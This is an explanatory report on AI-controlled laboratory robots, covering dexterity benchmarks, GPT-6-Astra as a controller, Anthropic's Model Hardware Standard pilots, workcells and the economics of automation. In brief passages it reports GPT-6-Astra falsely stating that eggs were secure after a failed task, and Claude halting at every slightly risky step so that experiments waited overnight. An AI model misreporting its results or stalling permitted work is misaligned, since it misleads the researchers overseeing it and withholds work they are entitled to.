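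One likely reason is that, before testing a later skill by itself, the team replayed the earlier movements to put the robot and glassware in the required position. In a continuous run, each later skill starts from whatever position the last one left, such as with a beaker that has slipped slightly in the fingers. The team also trained separate policies for the single skills and the combined tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

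Fifty attempts are too few to show that a robot is reliable enough for long procedures. A robot that succeeds 50 times out of 50 might still have a true success rate of only 94 per cent, because a robot with that rate would do so about one time in twenty. At 94 per cent per step, it would complete a 100-step procedure about once in 500 attempts. To show with the same confidence that a step succeeds at least 99 per cent of the time, a team would need about 300 successes in a row.

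Published percentages don't always measure how often a robot completes a whole task. *BioProVLA-Agent* (2026), which describes a robot system for biology laboratories, reports a "completion rate" for multi-step tasks that gives credit for each completed step. A robot that finished four out of five steps in every attempt would score 80 per cent without ever completing the task.

### Choosing the right thing to move

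A laboratory robot can also fail by carrying out the wrong action skilfully. *AutoBio* (Lan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated biology laboratory, with digital copies of real instruments, built to test policies that combine images, instructions and movement. The policies had large gaps in following instructions, reasoning about what the cameras showed, and precise handling.

*Labference* (2026) separates the choice of action from its execution. In its first experiment, a simulated robot has to bring a balance to a target reading, for example from 170 to 180 grams, by adding one weight of 10, 20, 50 or 100 grams. The team trained π0.5 and GR00T-N1.5, another robot policy, on 180 demonstrations each and gave each 50 attempts.

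π0.5 chose the correct weight in 20 per cent of attempts and GR00T-N1.5 in 18 per cent. Picking a weight at random would have been right 25 per cent of the time, so there is no sign that either policy used the reading on the balance. In one attempt π0.5 needed to add 10 grams and neatly transferred the 100-gram weight. The policies had learned how to move weights but not how to choose between them.

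A third system, in which a general-purpose GPT model controlled the robot, chose the correct weight in all ten attempts and completed eight. It dropped weights in the other two. π0.5 also completed eight of the ten attempts in which it chose the correct weight, so the GPT system's advantage seems to lie in choosing the weight. There were few attempts and the test conditions differed, so this comparison is only suggestive. The GPT system was slow, needing about 30 minutes of computation for about 50 seconds of movement.

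Many benchmarks don't test the newest policies. π0.5 dates from 2025, and Physical Intelligence had released π0.7 by the time Tang's team published its results. *Pipette* (2026), a simulated benchmark of 12 laboratory tasks, tests ACT, SmolVLA and π0, the model that preceded π0.5. Benchmark builders need policies they can download and retrain, and their tests take months to prepare. Published scores therefore probably underestimate what the best robots can do now, but measuring the gap would require running the newer models on the same tasks.

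### General models as robot controllers

One way around the weak reasoning of robot policies is to control robots with general-purpose AI models. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a technical report from October, tested OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra as a robot controller on 12 simulated benchmarks and eight real robots. The researchers did not retrain the model, but before the simulated tests they let it study recorded demonstrations and write notes and helper programs to use during the tests.

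On RoboDojo, a demanding set of simulated tabletop tasks, the team compared several ways of dividing the work between GPT-6-Astra and π0.5:

| Who controls the robot | Success rate |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% |
| GPT-6-Astra sets goals, π0.5 carries them out unchecked | 5.8% |
| GPT-6-Astra alone | 15.6% |
| π0.5 proposes movements, GPT-6-Astra checks and corrects them | 25.8% |
| The same, after GPT-6-Astra has studied demonstrations | 54.2% |

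π0.5 improved when GPT-6-Astra inspected each short run of proposed movements and could change or reject it. Better goals alone did not help. Studying demonstrations then doubled the success rate, but the model processed about seven times as many tokens (units of text and image data).

Extra time also helped GPT-6-Astra. When it controlled the robot by itself, with its notes from the demonstrations and up to ten times the usual number of movements, it reached 81.9 per cent on RoboDojo. It exceeded 95 per cent on several easier benchmarks. It could notice a failed grasp and try again in a different way.

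GPT-6-Astra had no training on the real robots and no demonstrations, so it relied on information that people had written about the robot and sometimes the task. It picked up rigid objects and put them down in 17 of 18 attempts. But it folded cloth in only two of four attempts on one robot, and it failed all 11 attempts, across three robots, to insert a plug. LabDex found the same weakness at inserting things, which chemists do whenever they put a tube in a rack or a stopper in a flask.

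Some of GPT-6-Astra's success depended on human preparation. With one pair of robot hands, it failed all three grasps it attempted. After people supplied ready-made grasping movements, it succeeded three times out of three. The model also showed initiative when one arm blocked its own camera's view of a vase. It moved the robot's other arm so that its camera could see the opening, then put the flower in.

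Speed remains a serious limit. The simulations pause while the model computes, so an average of 55 minutes of computation doesn't harm a task with about a minute of movement. Real cells and reactions would keep changing during that time. In a simulated kitchen where time kept running, GPT-6-Astra correctly decided to switch off the burner once an egg had set, but it acted about 90 seconds too late and the egg burned. An AI researcher that had to stop a chemical reaction at a particular moment would face the same problem.

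### Catching and repairing mistakes

The ability to recover from mistakes can matter more than avoiding them. Suppose a robot notices and repairs a share *r* of its failed steps before they cause further damage. Its effective success rate per step rises from *p* to

*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*

With *p* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.9, the robot fails at 5 per cent of steps and repairs 90 per cent of those failures, so its effective success rate per step is 99.5 per cent. Over 100 steps, the repairs raise its end-to-end success rate from 0.6 per cent to 61 per cent. If it repaired only half its failures, it would complete the procedure about 8 per cent of the time. To complete it 90 per cent of the time, the robot would have to repair about 98 per cent of its failures.

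GPT-6-Astra sometimes failed to detect its mistakes. In one simulation, it had to hang a mug on a peg. It inferred that the mug was hanging because the handle overlapped the peg in the camera image, but the mug ended up on the table. In another simulation, it reported that four eggs were securely in their holder when the task had failed.

Some mistakes can't be undone. GPT-6-Astra could stand a fallen cup upright, but it couldn't recover the spilled liquid. On a real robot, a hard collision can trigger a protective stop that the model can't clear, and repeated attempts can overheat the motors. For a laboratory robot, *r* therefore depends on the experiment as well as the robot, because a misplaced lid is easy to put back but contaminated cells may have to be thrown away.

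*LabApprentice* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses laboratory instruments to catch mistakes early. In this system, Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, writes and runs programs for a real Kinova arm with a two-fingered gripper. After each experimental step, the model records the presumed result, then checks it with a balance, a camera or another instrument. The model also saves useful programs and notes for later runs.

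One task was to pour equal amounts of water into two dishes. In the first three runs the model missed the target for at least one dish. It then measured how much water still flowed after it sent the arm the command to stop pouring, about 0.8 grams, and saved a rule to stop that much earlier. It hit both targets in the next two runs.

The final task was to make and test an electrically conducting gel. The model had to mix the ingredients, fill two moulds, heat them for two hours and measure the gels. At one point it acted as if it were holding a lid, but the camera images showed the lid on the bench. It picked the lid up again, checked its grip with a small test lift and continued. The run met all eight success criteria, took 3 hours and 39 minutes excluding time spent waiting for the operator, and cost about $36 in model use.

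Across the five tasks, the system met every criterion in 11 of the 14 runs in which it could save and reuse its work. The other three runs, all early attempts at pouring water, were partly successful. When the team repeated four of the tasks without any saved programs or notes, the system met every criterion in only two and cracked a mould in one of the others.

This is much better than π0.5's performance on the LabDex workflow, but the two tests are not directly comparable. In LabDex, a policy had to control a multi-fingered hand from camera images, while the LabApprentice model used a simple gripper, wrote its own programs and could stop to check each result. A human operator also stood by to refill containers, exchange vessels and change cables when the model prompted them. The team ran the full gel workflow only once, which shows that the system can complete it but gives almost no information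 about how often it would succeed.

### Completed movements and valid experiments

A robot may move every sample to the right place but kill the cells on the way. In *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), Xu, Wang and colleagues distinguish between the conditions a system commands, those that actually occur and those its instruments observe. For example, a robot might command a pipette to deliver 10 microlitres, but the pipette might deliver only 8, and a camera could easily miss the difference.

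The review therefore proposes counting four things separately: completed actions, valid experiments, progress over a series of experiments, and confirmed scientific claims. LabDex mainly measures completed actions, since having glassware in the right place does not show that a solution has the right concentration. Labference also requires a stable reading within 1 gram of the target. Benchmarks are also beginning to include more of what happens during an experiment. *DexBioLab* (2026) adds flames, vapour and bubbles to its simulated laboratory, which change the robot's camera images while it works.

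A robot that handles 95 per cent of samples successfully can still distort a result, depending on which samples it fails on. If it drops tubes at random, the researchers lose some data, but if it drops mostly the tubes with the most viscous contents, the surviving samples no longer represent the original set and their average will be biased. Xu, Wang and colleagues warn that missing data in experiments can depend on how the work went and on the outcome itself.

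The gel experiment comes closer to a valid result because the team measured the product. The robot's two gels had conductivities of 0.71 and 1.12 siemens per metre, and a gel the researchers made by hand from the same recipe also measured 0.71. That match is more informative than the published range for similar gels, which includes both of the robot's gels but is very wide (0.01 to 2.2). But the researchers made only one gel by hand, so it is unclear whether the 58 per cent difference between the robot's gels is normal or a sign of uneven work.

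Robots can carry out some complete experiments despite low scores on dexterity benchmarks. In *Embodied Science Agents* (2026), Chen, Lu and colleagues report that a dual-arm robot ran 15 consecutive rounds of an experiment on treating dyed wastewater without human intervention. Software chose new conditions after each round, and the share of light passing through the treated water rose from 82 to 99.7 per cent. The team calculated that this corresponds to removing 98.5 per cent of the remaining dye.

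The light measurement is good evidence that the treatment removed the colour, regardless of how often the robot's individual movements succeeded. It does not show that the water was safe, because a dye can lose its colour by breaking down into other compounds. Testing for those compounds would mean preparing separate samples and operating a different instrument.

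## Instruments built for people to operate

Robots need dexterity in a laboratory partly because the equipment there is designed for human hands. A benchtop centrifuge, which separates mixtures by spinning them, automates only the spinning. A person opens the lid, puts tubes in opposite pairs so that the rotor balances, closes the lid, sets the speed and time on a panel and presses start. If the machine rattles, they stop it and check the balance. When the run ends, they lift the tubes out without stirring up what has settled at the bottom, and wipe up anything that leaked.

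### What an instrument leaves to its operator

An instrument is built for people to operate if its normal use requires a person to work its controls, read its display, load it or maintain it. Most instruments need a person for several of these tasks, and automating one still leaves the others to be done by hand.

| What the design assumes | Example | What an AI system would need instead |
|---|---|---|
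| Fingers on the controls | Knobs, latches, a touchscreen | A programming interface, or a robot that can work the controls |
| A person at the maker's own program | A plate reader that runs only from a window on a computer screen | A way in for other software |
| A reader of manuals, or an experienced user | The safe load of a robot arm, printed in a booklet | The same facts in a file |
| Hands to load and unload | Tubes in a rotor, a slide under a microscope | A robot arm, and a door that opens by itself |
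| Regular care | Cleaning a nozzle, calibrating against a reference sample | Self-cleaning parts, or a robot that can do the work |

Some instruments have no programming interface, the set of commands that other programs can send to a device. Others have one that works only with the maker's software, which ties the laboratory to that maker. *PyLabRobot* (Wierenga, Golas and colleagues, 2023) notes that many liquid handlers have interfaces specific to one type of robot and operating system, so laboratories can't easily share methods. Argonne National Laboratory's *Growth Curve* describes a robotic platform there for testing antibiotics on bacteria. For two years, the platform relied on one company's software to coordinate all its instruments.

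Problems multiply when an experiment needs several devices. *Model Hardware Standard*, noze's summary of several laboratories' experiences, describes a microscope at Janelia, a biomedical research campus in Virginia, that needed seven programs from different makers. Someone had to start them in a fixed order. Arco Bast, a scientist there, told Buntz (*Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D*, 2026) that connecting even a camera to a microscope's moving stage used to take custom software, and that complicated experiments took weeks of this work.

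### Why so few instruments are automated

Nautilus reports that an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 distinct scientific instruments are in use, and that only a few hundred have automated versions. Michelle Lee, the founder of the robotics start-up Medra, told the magazine that a normal centrifuge costs $2,000 and an automated one $80,000, although the difference is "really just software".

If the difference is so small, the price needs explaining. Nautilus's answer is that the market for automated instruments is too small to justify large production runs. Suppose each unit costs *c* to make, and the maker spends *F* once on design, testing and support software. If it sells *n* units, it must charge at least

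*c* + *F*/*n*

to recover its costs. With invented figures of $5,000 for *c* and $7.5 million for *F*, a maker that sells 100 units has to charge $80,000 each. If it sold 10,000, it could charge $5,750. But few laboratories will pay $80,000 for a centrifuge, so the maker never reaches the volume that would bring the price down. An automated centrifuge is also of little use if a person still has to carry its tubes to the next instrument, so each laboratory has reason to wait until the neighbouring instruments are automated too.

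Lee has a stake in the price comparison, because Medra sells an alternative to automated instruments. Nautilus gives no source for the count of automated instruments, which depends on what qualifies as automated. The count would probably be much higher if it included every instrument that accepts commands from a computer, and lower if it included only those that a robot can load. The centrifuge comparison is a single example, and the two kinds of centrifuge usually differ in more than software. One made for robots typically opens its own lid and stops its rotor in a known position, so that an arm can find the tubes. The economic argument still doesn't depend on the exact figures, because specialised equipment with few buyers is expensive in any industry.

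Laboratories can work around the problem by giving their instruments a common software language, using robots to operate unmodified instruments, or redesigning the laboratory for machines.

### A common software language

Computers have controlled some instruments for decades. King dates the first direct control of laboratory equipment by an AI system to 1990, in work by Jan Żytkow and colleagues. It is harder to avoid writing new software for every combination of devices. If each of *n* devices has to exchange data with every other, and each pair needs its own translator, a laboratory needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 translators, or 21 for seven devices. With a shared language, each device needs only one piece of software, so seven devices need seven, and an eighth adds one more instead of seven.

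Shared languages for controlling instruments already exist. noze lists SiLA 2, a standard for laboratory instruments from 2018, and OPC UA, which is common in industry. PyLabRobot gives programmers one set of commands for liquid handlers from different makers. These tools let machines and programmers communicate, but an AI system also has to learn what an unfamiliar instrument does and how to avoid damaging it.

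In August 2026 Anthropic introduced the Model Hardware Standard (MHS) to provide that information along with the commands. The company developed it with Janelia, released it as a research preview to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers, and plans to make it open source later. Any AI model can use it, including models from Anthropic's competitors.

The basic component is a driver, software that lets a computer read data from a device and send it commands. An MHS driver reduces a device's functions to a few simple commands, chiefly "read" and "write". With a heating block, for example, an AI agent could read the current temperature or write a new target of 37 degrees. The driver also announces the device on the laboratory's network in a standard format, so that agents and other devices can find it.

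Next, the user adds information that isn't in the code. They might note in plain English that the block takes ten minutes to settle and that the samples spoil above 42 degrees. They can write these notes themselves or let an AI agent interview them. The driver uses the notes to generate a reference file that lists what the device can measure, which settings an agent may change and which safety limits apply. An agent that has never used the device reads this file first.

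*Holding the Light* (2026), an account by QuEra, a quantum computing company that tested MHS, explains that the standard enforces these limits at the connection to the hardware, independently of the model. If the agent requested 60 degrees, the driver would reject the command. SiliconANGLE gives the example of a cap on a microscope's laser power, since too much light can damage a sample. This protects against careless or mistaken commands, but only where someone has set the right limit. A laboratory that forgot to record the 42-degree limit could still lose its samples to such a command.

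Finally, the agent can turn what it has learned into a script, an ordinary program that sends a series of commands without calling the model. Scripts are important because models respond too slowly for some tasks, as when GPT-6-Astra burnt the egg. A script can respond in a fraction of a second and behaves the same way each time, and people can inspect its steps before running it.

### Relocking a laser

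The most thorough test took place at QuEra, which builds quantum computers that use lasers to control individual atoms. The lasers must hold a very precise frequency, and vibration or a change in temperature can shift it. A laser's internal filters favour certain wavelengths, so after a strong disturbance it may settle at the wrong one and still look stable. Undoing the change on the fine control doesn't restore the correct wavelength. An operator has to sweep a coarser control far enough to dislodge the laser from the wrong wavelength, ease off at the right moment, and check the result against an independent reference. This took experts 5 to 10 minutes, and they sometimes had to drive to the laboratory at night to do it.

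Four QuEra specialists had spent two to three weeks writing a recovery script, but it handled only the faults they had anticipated. The company then connected Anthropic's model Claude to a test laser through MHS. Claude proposed a recovery procedure, tried it, examined the readings and revised it, often working overnight. Engineers set the scope and reviewed each step. More than once, the laser specialist stopped Claude from pursuing a plausible but wrong approach.

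The resulting script reads the instruments, identifies the kind of disturbance and chooses a response. QuEra tested it on seven kinds of disturbance, a hundred times each. The script had no information about the cause, and it restored the laser in 695 of the 700 trials, or 99.3 per cent. Simpler recoveries took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds, and the hardest took about 10 to 14. QuEra traced all five failures to one condition in the test equipment, and the script never reported success when the laser was at the wrong wavelength. During the weeks of the pilot, the laser also jumped to a wrong wavelength 43 times by itself, and the system recovered it every time.

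QuEra also asked Claude to tune the laser, which meant adjusting twelve settings that affect one another. Claude tried about 12,500 combinations and cut the remaining noise to a fifth. On an instrument Claude had not used for tuning, Claude's settings matched an experienced specialist's across most of the range and removed a peak of noise the specialist had missed. Claude then worked out the settings for a second wavelength in one night. Setting up a new wavelength had previously taken weeks.

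QuEra is promoting its own computers, but the 700 trials are much stronger evidence than a demonstration video. But they involved one laser on a dedicated test bench, and QuEra had not yet installed the script on live machines. The task also suits software unusually well, because the script makes only electronic adjustments and nobody has to load a sample, clean a nozzle or open a lid. When a physical part failed, according to noze, Claude could not diagnose the fault. Claude also stopped before any step it judged even slightly risky, so some experiments waited all night for a person to approve the next step.

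### Moving liquids and plates

Two other pilots came closer to everyday laboratory work. In one, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University wanted to measure how an effect changes with a substance's concentration. They had a liquid handler, a robot arm, several cameras and a plate reader, which measures light from the small wells of a plastic plate. Three computers with incompatible software ran the equipment. According to noze, the arm read commands from files in a folder, the liquid handler accepted only an old style of Windows command, and the plate reader had no programming interface, only an on-screen program for a person to operate. Writing the drivers and coordinating software took about eight hours, compared with the several weeks a supplier usually takes.

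The top concentration in the first experiment was too high, so the readings levelled off and no curve fitted them well. The AI agent discarded that plate, halved the top concentration from 200 to 100 micrograms per millilitre and ran a fresh plate. It accepted the new result without asking anyone. Anthropic reports that such experiments went about three times as fast as before.

The researchers also deliberately introduced six faults, including a missing plate, a plate turned the wrong way and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved. This is the most direct evidence so far that the safety checks work, but all six faults were detectable before the run began. A plate that slips halfway through a transfer is harder to catch, and six faults are a small sample of what can go wrong.

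Genentech, a biotechnology company, had Claude coordinate a liquid handler, a robot arm and a plate reader to measure the protein in a sample. Claude had to find pipetting speeds that matched an expert's transfers as closely as possible. It settled on about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for a protein solution, which Genentech's specialists considered reasonable. The match with the expert's transfers was much closer for water than for the protein solution. An AI system can therefore adapt a liquid handler to an unfamiliar liquid by experiment, which partly makes up for the robot's lack of touch. Genentech's staff still had to explain that foam in the samples was a physical fault, not a software error.

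### Where software stops

MHS does not yet work with equipment that lacks a programming interface. Alek Kemeny, who works on the standard at Anthropic, says in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with new way for scientists* (Forlini, 2026) that the company is helping manufacturers build the interface into new products and add connections to existing ones. The plate reader at Carnegie Mellon suggests that software may be able to operate some instruments that lack a programming interface by using the maker's on-screen program, as a person would. This requires a computer that runs the instrument, so it would not work for equipment controlled only by a dial and a switch.

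How far the standard spreads will depend on instrument makers. Jonah Cool, also of Anthropic, told Forlini that the company wants to keep scientists from being locked in to one supplier, but a supplier that profits from lock-in has little reason to help. Still, Tecan is adding support to its liquid handlers, Universal Robots plans to do so for its arms, and QIAGEN is testing the standard on a machine that purifies DNA and RNA. One early user, Tetsuwan Scientific, writes instructions such as "spin at 15,000 rpm for five minutes" without naming a centrifuge. Its software then finds a suitable machine on the network and converts the instruction into that machine's settings, so a laboratory can change suppliers without rewriting its experiments.

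Even if every maker joined, people or robots would still have to load the instruments, because the driver can start a centrifuge but can't put tubes in it. The robotic arms at Carnegie Mellon and Genentech moved plates between instruments, but plates are among the easiest laboratory objects for a robot to carry. Somebody also had to set up the equipment around them.

### Connecting to unfamiliar equipment

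AI models are also getting better at connecting to devices without a standard. In August 2025 Anthropic divided eight of its researchers, none of them roboticists, into two teams and asked them to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with access to Claude took about half as long as the other team. At that time Claude could not do the job alone, and got stuck connecting to the robot.

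*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated the test in June 2026 with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, and no human team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt and approved Claude's commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, such as connecting to the robot's camera, Claude took 9 minutes and 35 seconds on average over three trials. In the earlier test, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the team without it took 361. The newer model needed about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude.

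Claude still failed to fetch the ball. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but it controlled the pushes poorly. The volunteers' programs had also failed at this stage, though the volunteers could nudge the ball back when they steered the robot by hand. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked, and Ilie and colleagues think a current Claude model probably could too, given more time and better supporting software. The results fit the pattern of the laser pilot. Within ten months, working out how to communicate with a device went from being an obstacle to taking minutes, but physical contact remained difficult.

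A laboratory also needs to know whether an AI agent that handles familiar tasks well on an instrument will handle new ones. Johnson and Abshire (2026), in *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize*, studied this with agents that control X-ray microscopes, which image the inside of an object in 3D. Both work for Zeiss, which makes the microscopes. They tried 105 set-ups, which differed in the language model, the number of cooperating agents and the documents the agents could consult. Their 53 tests ranged from a single movement of the microscope to whole imaging procedures, for a total of 1,949 runs.

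They then trained a statistical model to predict which runs would succeed. Its score is the chance that it ranks a successful run above a failed one, so guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.78 for new set-ups on familiar tests, but only 0.55 on tests it had never seen, which is hardly better than guessing. It had mainly learned which tests were easy. The set-up that does best on current tasks may therefore not do best on new ones, so a laboratory has to test an agent on each new kind of work.

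Despite this finding, the chosen agent carried out five tasks on a real microscope that were not in the original tests. It centred a plastic object, measured it, chose an exposure time, took the images and counted the holes larger than a millimetre. Counting holes was the least reliable step over three repeats because the agent wrote new image-analysis code each time, whereas it used fixed, tested programs to move the microscope. Adding more agents took more time and computing but didn't consistently help. The models in the study, up to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, are no longer the newest, so current agents may do better at the analysis.

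### Robots that use ordinary instruments

A robot that could open lids and press buttons would make most instruments usable without help from their makers. According to Nautilus, the Zymark Corporation was already selling a two-foot robotic arm, the Zymate, about two decades after the first automated blood analysers appeared in 1957. The Zymate could pipette, pour and press buttons, but like a liquid handler, it could only repeat fixed movements.

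In 2020 Benjamin Burger, Andrew Cooper and colleagues at the University of Liverpool used a mobile robotic chemist to search for better catalysts that use light to produce hydrogen from water. The robot, an industrial arm on a wheeled base, drove between workstations, carried racks of vials and loaded the instruments. Software used the earlier results to choose each batch of mixtures, varying ten quantities at once. In eight days the robot ran 688 experiments and found mixtures six times as active as those it had started with.

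The team described this as automating the researcher instead of the instruments, but it had carefully prepared the laboratory for the robot. The robot navigated with a laser scanner and corrected its position at each station by touch, without cameras. The stations stood in known places, took standard vials and received commands from a computer. The robot therefore needed much less dexterity than a chemist, and it could not have started work in a laboratory that had not been prepared for it. The work showed that one arm could serve many separate instruments, so a laboratory did not have to build a machine around each experiment.

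Medra wants to remove more of this preparation. It combines general-purpose arms of the kind found in car factories with software that responds to what happens at the bench. The robots are meant to handle ordinary pipettes, centrifuges and tubes. Scientists would train them much as they train a new assistant, by watching them work and interrupting with corrections such as "stop", "try again" or "put the tip in deeper". Lee argues that one adaptable robot can work with many cheap instruments, so a laboratory needn't buy an expensive automated version of each.

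This approach does not solve the problem of dexterity. In the LabDex chemistry tests, even the best robot policy usually failed to press a heater switch. A command through a programming interface would have switched the heater on unless the equipment failed. Pressing buttons with a robot finger makes sense only where no such command exists. Medra can choose tasks that its arms already do well, and Lee accepts that human-level dexterity is still years away. Nautilus gives no success rates for Medra's robots, so it is unclear how much of an ordinary laboratory's work they can take over now.

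A single robot is also slow because, like a single technician, it can load only one instrument at a time and has to cross the room between them. Working through the night makes up for some of this, and a laboratory can buy more robots, but in a layout designed for people, several robots may have to wait for the same narrow bench.

### Laboratories laid out for machines

Laboratories can avoid many of these difficulties by arranging equipment so that robots need very little dexterity. The usual arrangement is a workcell, several instruments joined by robot arms or tracks and run by scheduling software. It works largely because of the microplate, a plastic tray of small wells with a standard outline of about 128 by 85 millimetres. The same gripper fits plates with 96 or 384 wells. An arm can move plates between known positions thousands of times without having to measure their shape or weight.

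*Future proof automated plate loading*, from Molecular Devices, describes a simple workcell with a plate reader, a plate washer, an arm and storage for 40 plates. A person puts the plates in storage by hand, and the arm then loads them into the instruments. The iBioFoundry at the University of Illinois has a larger system, in which scheduling software coordinates instruments through three arms. According to iBioFoundry, some units swing out so that people can use them separately. This is a useful compromise, because an instrument inside a workcell would otherwise be unavailable for other work.

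Traditional workcells are hard to change. An arm fixed in the middle can reach only a limited number of instruments, and it can become the bottleneck. If each plate needs six transfers of 30 seconds, the arm spends three minutes on it and can handle at most 20 plates an hour, however many instruments surround it. Ginkgo Bioworks' *Automation designed to adapt* adds that buyers of such systems face long delivery times, must commit to particular equipment in advance, and often have to rebuild extensively to expand. Ginkgo sells a competing design, but these objections follow from the geometry of the workcell.

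The alternative is to build the workcell from interchangeable units. Under Argonne's conventions, set out in *rpl workcell*, each instrument, robot or camera is a module. Modules sit on carts, carts join to form a workcell, and mobile robots can link several workcells. One example has 12 modules on eight carts. Each of Ginkgo's carts has an instrument, a robot arm and a section of track inside an enclosure. Plates travel along the track, and the arm in each cart lifts them off. The arms work at the same time, so adding an instrument also adds the capacity to load it. The company told R&D World that connecting another cart takes about ten minutes. That figure is presumably for an instrument the control software already supports, since adding support for a new kind takes longer.

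Ginkgo, based in Boston, has built an entire laboratory this way. Michigan Public's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) describes one-armed machines in glass cases, with a large screen showing each robot's tasks for the day. In March 2026 the company opened it to customers as a cloud laboratory, a central, largely automated laboratory that they use remotely. Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) reports that the laboratory has more than 70 instruments. These are mostly standard models, so the redesign is in the equipment around them, with the cart doing the handling that the instrument was designed to leave to a person.

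OpenAI's GPT-5 has already used this laboratory to find ways to make proteins outside living cells more cheaply. GPT-5 designed the experiments, and Ginkgo Bioworks' equipment ran them. Over six rounds, they tested 36,000 combinations of ingredients and conditions, which would be impractical by hand. Ginkgo reports that the work cut the cost of the reactions by 40 per cent compared with the best previous method. The company now sells the improved mixture.

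The task suited the laboratory because every reaction was a small volume of liquid that fitted in a well. Much research doesn't take that form. A chemist's flask, a slice of tissue or a live mouse can't travel on a track made for plates, and changing the experiment to fit the plate may change what it can reveal. People also still bring in supplies and repair broken machines. Some designs allow more variety within these limits. The pipetting robot at the centre of a system built by NIST, the American standards institute, has a deck more than two metres long with 71 tracks for interchangeable holders, and the instruments in the cabinet beside it can be swapped for each experiment. But someone has to choose and fit the holders and instruments before the robot can begin.

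## When automating an experiment pays

Preparing a robot for an experiment takes the same effort whether it runs the experiment once or ten thousand times. Research scientists usually run an experiment a few times, look at the results and change something. Many automation engineers conclude that most laboratory work stays manual because scientists rarely repeat it exactly, not because machines can't do it. They argue that a laboratory with enough engineers could automate nearly everything.

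Lack of dexterity may explain why machines don't do tasks such as fitting a live mouse's head into a frame. But much of biology consists of moving small volumes of liquid between tubes and plates, which machines have done well for decades, yet some well-funded biology companies own liquid handlers that hardly anyone uses. For this kind of work, the effort of preparing the machine explains the lack of use better than poor dexterity does.

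### What an engineer has to specify

A person pipetting by hand takes about fifteen seconds per transfer. They watch the liquid enter the tip and adjust if something looks wrong. A liquid handler adjusts very little by itself, so an engineer has to specify almost every detail of the transfer beforehand.

The script has to include every step of each transfer, such as picking up a tip, drawing 5 microlitres from well A1 of one plate, releasing it into well B1 of another and changing the tip. The engineer also has to choose the settings for each liquid, known as its liquid class. These include how fast to draw the liquid up and release it, how long to wait before lifting the tip, how much air to blow out at the end, and about a dozen others. Finding settings that work is easy for water but can take many attempts for a thick liquid.

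The software also needs an exact map of the machine's deck, with the position of every plate, reservoir and tip rack, the size of the wells and the height of their rims. If the laboratory buys plates from a different supplier, the engineer may have to measure the new plates and enter their dimensions. Even then, a run can fail because a tip didn't seat properly, a sensor didn't detect the liquid or something clogged.

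### The break-even point

Automation for a moderately complex protocol (the written procedure for an experiment) probably takes about forty hours to set up, which costs $4,000 at $100 an hour. The set-up adds $0.40 to the cost of each run if the laboratory does 10,000 runs. It adds $80 if the laboratory does only 50, in which case it might as well have a person do the work.

Let *C* be the set-up cost, *h* the cost of one run by hand and *m* the cost of one run by machine. Then *n* runs cost *nh* by hand and *C* + *nm* by machine. The two are equal when the number of runs is

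*n*\* = *C* / (*h* − *m*)

Suppose a run costs $20 by hand and $5 by machine, so each automated run saves $15. If set-up costs $4,000, automation pays for itself after 267 runs. If an AI system cut the set-up to one hour, automation would pay for itself after 7 runs.

| Set-up time | Set-up cost | Runs needed to break even | Set-up cost per run over 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | $4,000 | 267 | $80 |
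| 8 hours | $800 | 54 | $16 |
| 1 hour | $100 | 7 | $2 |

Lower running costs would help much less. Even if the machine cost nothing to run, a laboratory that spent forty hours on set-up would still need 200 runs to break even.

The machine's cost per run, *m*, includes electricity, a share of the purchase price, the time of whoever watches the machine, and failed runs. If one run in five fails and has to be repeated, a successful run costs $6.25 instead of $5, and more if the failure destroys a scarce sample. For a robot as unreliable as those in the chemistry tests, *m* could easily exceed *h*, and then automation would not pay however often the laboratory repeated the experiment.

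The formula also leaves out experiments that people could hardly do by hand. Testing 10,000 compounds at eight concentrations each takes 80,000 wells. At fifteen seconds a well, one person would need 333 hours to add a single liquid to all of them, and their technique would probably become less consistent as they tired.

### Thirty-six thousand versions of one experiment

GPT-5's search for cheaper protein production at Ginkgo Bioworks was close to an ideal case for automation. The method, cell-free protein synthesis, makes proteins using the contents of broken-open bacteria. GPT-5 had to find the mixture of ingredients that made a green fluorescent protein at the lowest cost per gram. Because the protein glows, an instrument can measure how much each mixture made.

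In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues report that the 36,000 mixtures filled more than 580 plates, 480 of them in the six rounds of the main search. Each plate held 78 mixtures, in four wells each. The ingredient amounts changed from plate to plate, but the sequence of instruments stayed largely the same, so the engineers could reuse one set-up. Even if that set-up had cost $100,000, it would have added less than $3 to the cost of each mixture.

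GPT-5 designed the mixtures, interpreted the results and suggested new ingredients. A program rejected any design that the equipment could not execute, and only two of the 480 plates had basic flaws. In one of them, GPT-5 had converted units incorrectly, and every well contained only glucose and ribose.

However, Ginkgo's staff, not GPT-5, did the set-up. They wrote all the robot protocols and prepared and loaded the ingredients. In the first round, GPT-5 noted that wells with identical contents gave readings that varied by more than 40 per cent. The staff then tested the solutions by hand, diluted some so the machine could dispense them more accurately, and changed others that had been forming solids. Typical variation fell to 17 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) lists human oversight of protocol improvements and reagent handling among the project's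 limitations.

The 40 per cent saving came from a mixture that made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the previous record. GPT-5's designs were only part of the reason. After the third round, Ginkgo's staff improved the bacterial extract and switched to a different DNA template. GPT-5 also gained internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper that described the previous record. Performance jumped in the next round, but we can't tell from the campaign how much each change contributed.

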